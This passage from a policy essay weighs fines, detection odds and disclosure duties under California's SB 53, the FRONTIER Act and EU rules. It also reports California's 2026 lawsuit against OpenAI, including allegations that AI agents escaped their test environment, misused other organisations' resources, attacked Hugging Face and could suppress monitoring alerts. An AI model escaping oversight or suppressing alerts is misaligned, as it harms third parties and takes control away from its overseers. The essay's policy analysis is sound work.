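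Only the European fine is large enough. The FRONTIER Act's fine would exceed the gain after 200 days if detection were certain, but with a 25% chance of detection, the company would have to hide the result for more than 800 days before the average fine exceeded the gain. One cover-up might also break several rules. If the company omitted the failure from its report, lied about it and ignored its own framework, California could seek up to $3 million, still a tiny fraction of the gain.

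These are maximum fines, and regulators often impose less or nothing, as happened for years with unreported clinical trials. If companies expect AI laws to be enforced the same way, p is close to zero and the size of the fine hardly matters.

SB 53 is better suited to duties that outsiders can check. Anyone can see whether a company has published a framework, so the chance of detecting a failure to publish is close to 100%. If writing the framework costs $300,000, a $1 million fine is more than enough to deter a company from skipping it. The law gives companies a good reason to publish the documents it requires, but a much weaker reason to include their worst results.

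A company that is caught can also lose customers, staff or government contracts. If exposure would cost the developer $900 million in lost business, the $1 million fine under SB 53 would bring the total to $901 million, or about $225 million on average at a 25% chance of being caught. That would be enough to deter it. The fine adds almost nothing to that total, but the law can still help by protecting the employee who exposes the lie. The law can't do much to deter a company whose customers don't care whether it lied.

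Lawmakers can raise the chance of detection as well as the fine. Under the European rules, an audit that raised the chance of detection from 10% to 20% would increase the average cost in this example from $150 million to $300 million, enough to change the company's decision. Under SB 53, the fine would be too small to change the decision even if detection were certain, so California would need to raise it too.

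### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The title of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute. The title doesn't cite SB 53, but the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices, which lets the state sue over breaches of other laws.

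The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, in the weeks before the attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their testing environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. It learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state also alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards when it experiments with its models. No court has ruled on these allegations.

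OpenAI told the California attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Not all of these cases were cyberattacks. The state complains that OpenAI has told it little else. Its complaint describes OpenAI's answers to subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), which cites CyberScoop.

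OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since the attack. He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to.

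California wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the total would be only $400,000. But courts can count each misleading communication separately. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation. The old consumer law could therefore cost OpenAI more than SB 53.

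Taking back the profits would not be enough to deter other companies. If a company has a 25% chance of losing a $200 million gain, it still keeps $150 million on average. A court order could matter more, especially if it required OpenAI to accept outside monitoring.

### Objections to compulsory disclosure

The lawsuit illustrates the objection that disclosure rules punish companies for looking for problems. The state's evidence includes OpenAI's own reports that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and that more capable models become harder to supervise. Another company's lawyers might conclude that not running such tests is safer.

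Even without a lawsuit, a duty to publish can make testing less attractive. Suppose a test costs $2 million and is equally likely to come out well or badly. A good result brings in $10 million of extra sales, and a bad one loses $10 million if the company publishes it. A company that can hide bad results gains $5 million on average from testing, or $3 million after paying for the test. A company that must publish everything gains nothing on average and is $2 million worse off, so it has a financial reason not to test. (This assumes that customers don't already treat silence as bad news.)

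Lawmakers can answer this by requiring companies to run the tests as well as disclose the results, as the EU does. SB 53 does so only indirectly. A large developer must explain how it assesses dangerous abilities and then follow that plan, but it can choose a plan with few tests. Lawmakers could also treat companies more leniently if they report problems promptly. American aviation regulators generally waive penalties for pilots who accidentally break a rule and report it to a confidential safety program within ten days. A similar rule for AI should not protect companies that knowingly took a risk or misled the public about it.

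Another objection is that companies will comply without telling readers much. SB 53 makes this worse in one respect, because a company can be penalized for breaking its own framework but not for writing a vague one. The required summaries can also be so general that readers can't compare companies.

The FRONTIER Act would deal with this partly by setting minimum requirements for frameworks. Its verification organisations would also have to judge whether a company's protections were adequate, and could lose their licences if models they had approved turned out not to be safe enough. But the bill defines protections as adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest verifiers could easily disagree about whether they do. A requirement to report the elicitation, baseline and uncertainty of each test would be easier to enforce, and regulators could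 base it on STREAM.

The burden on smaller firms is a weaker objection to these laws than to AI regulation in general. A start-up that builds on someone else's model or trains a modest one has no duties under SB 53, and even a small company that trains a very large model has to publish only basic facts. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a stronger objection from Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group. He argues that inconsistent state laws are especially costly for smaller businesses and could lead some services to withdraw from certain states. His group estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but the figure rests on the group's own assumptions and covers AI laws of every kind.

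A federal law could make state rules consistent without lowering the standard. Alan Butler, of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. States can also copy one another, as New York largely did with California's SB 53, so that a company can write one report for both states.

However, revenue thresholds can exempt the wrong companies. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no products could train an extremely capable model without counting as a large developer in California. The FRONTIER Act's spending test is designed for such companies, but its "large" tier would still exclude any with revenue of less than $50 million over three years. Covering companies that meet either a revenue or a spending threshold would close this gap.

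The laws also apply to foreign developers, but enforcing them abroad is harder. The EU requires companies based elsewhere to appoint a representative in Europe. But California would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no staff or property in the United States. Regulators also can't recall copies of a model once the company has published it for download.

Some foreign models also fall below the computing thresholds. By the usual estimate, DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train V3, released in December 2024. That is about a third of the European threshold and 3% of the American ones. The EU can also designate a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities. SB 53 has no such provision, but it requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

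Lawmakers have more influence over foreign companies that want to sell to local customers. The EU can restrict a model or order its withdrawal, which may worry a foreign developer more than a fine. If anyone can download a model, governments can pay evaluators to test it and publish the results. Governments wouldn't learn what the developer had found in its own tests, but customers could at least compare the results with the reports of companies that follow the rules.
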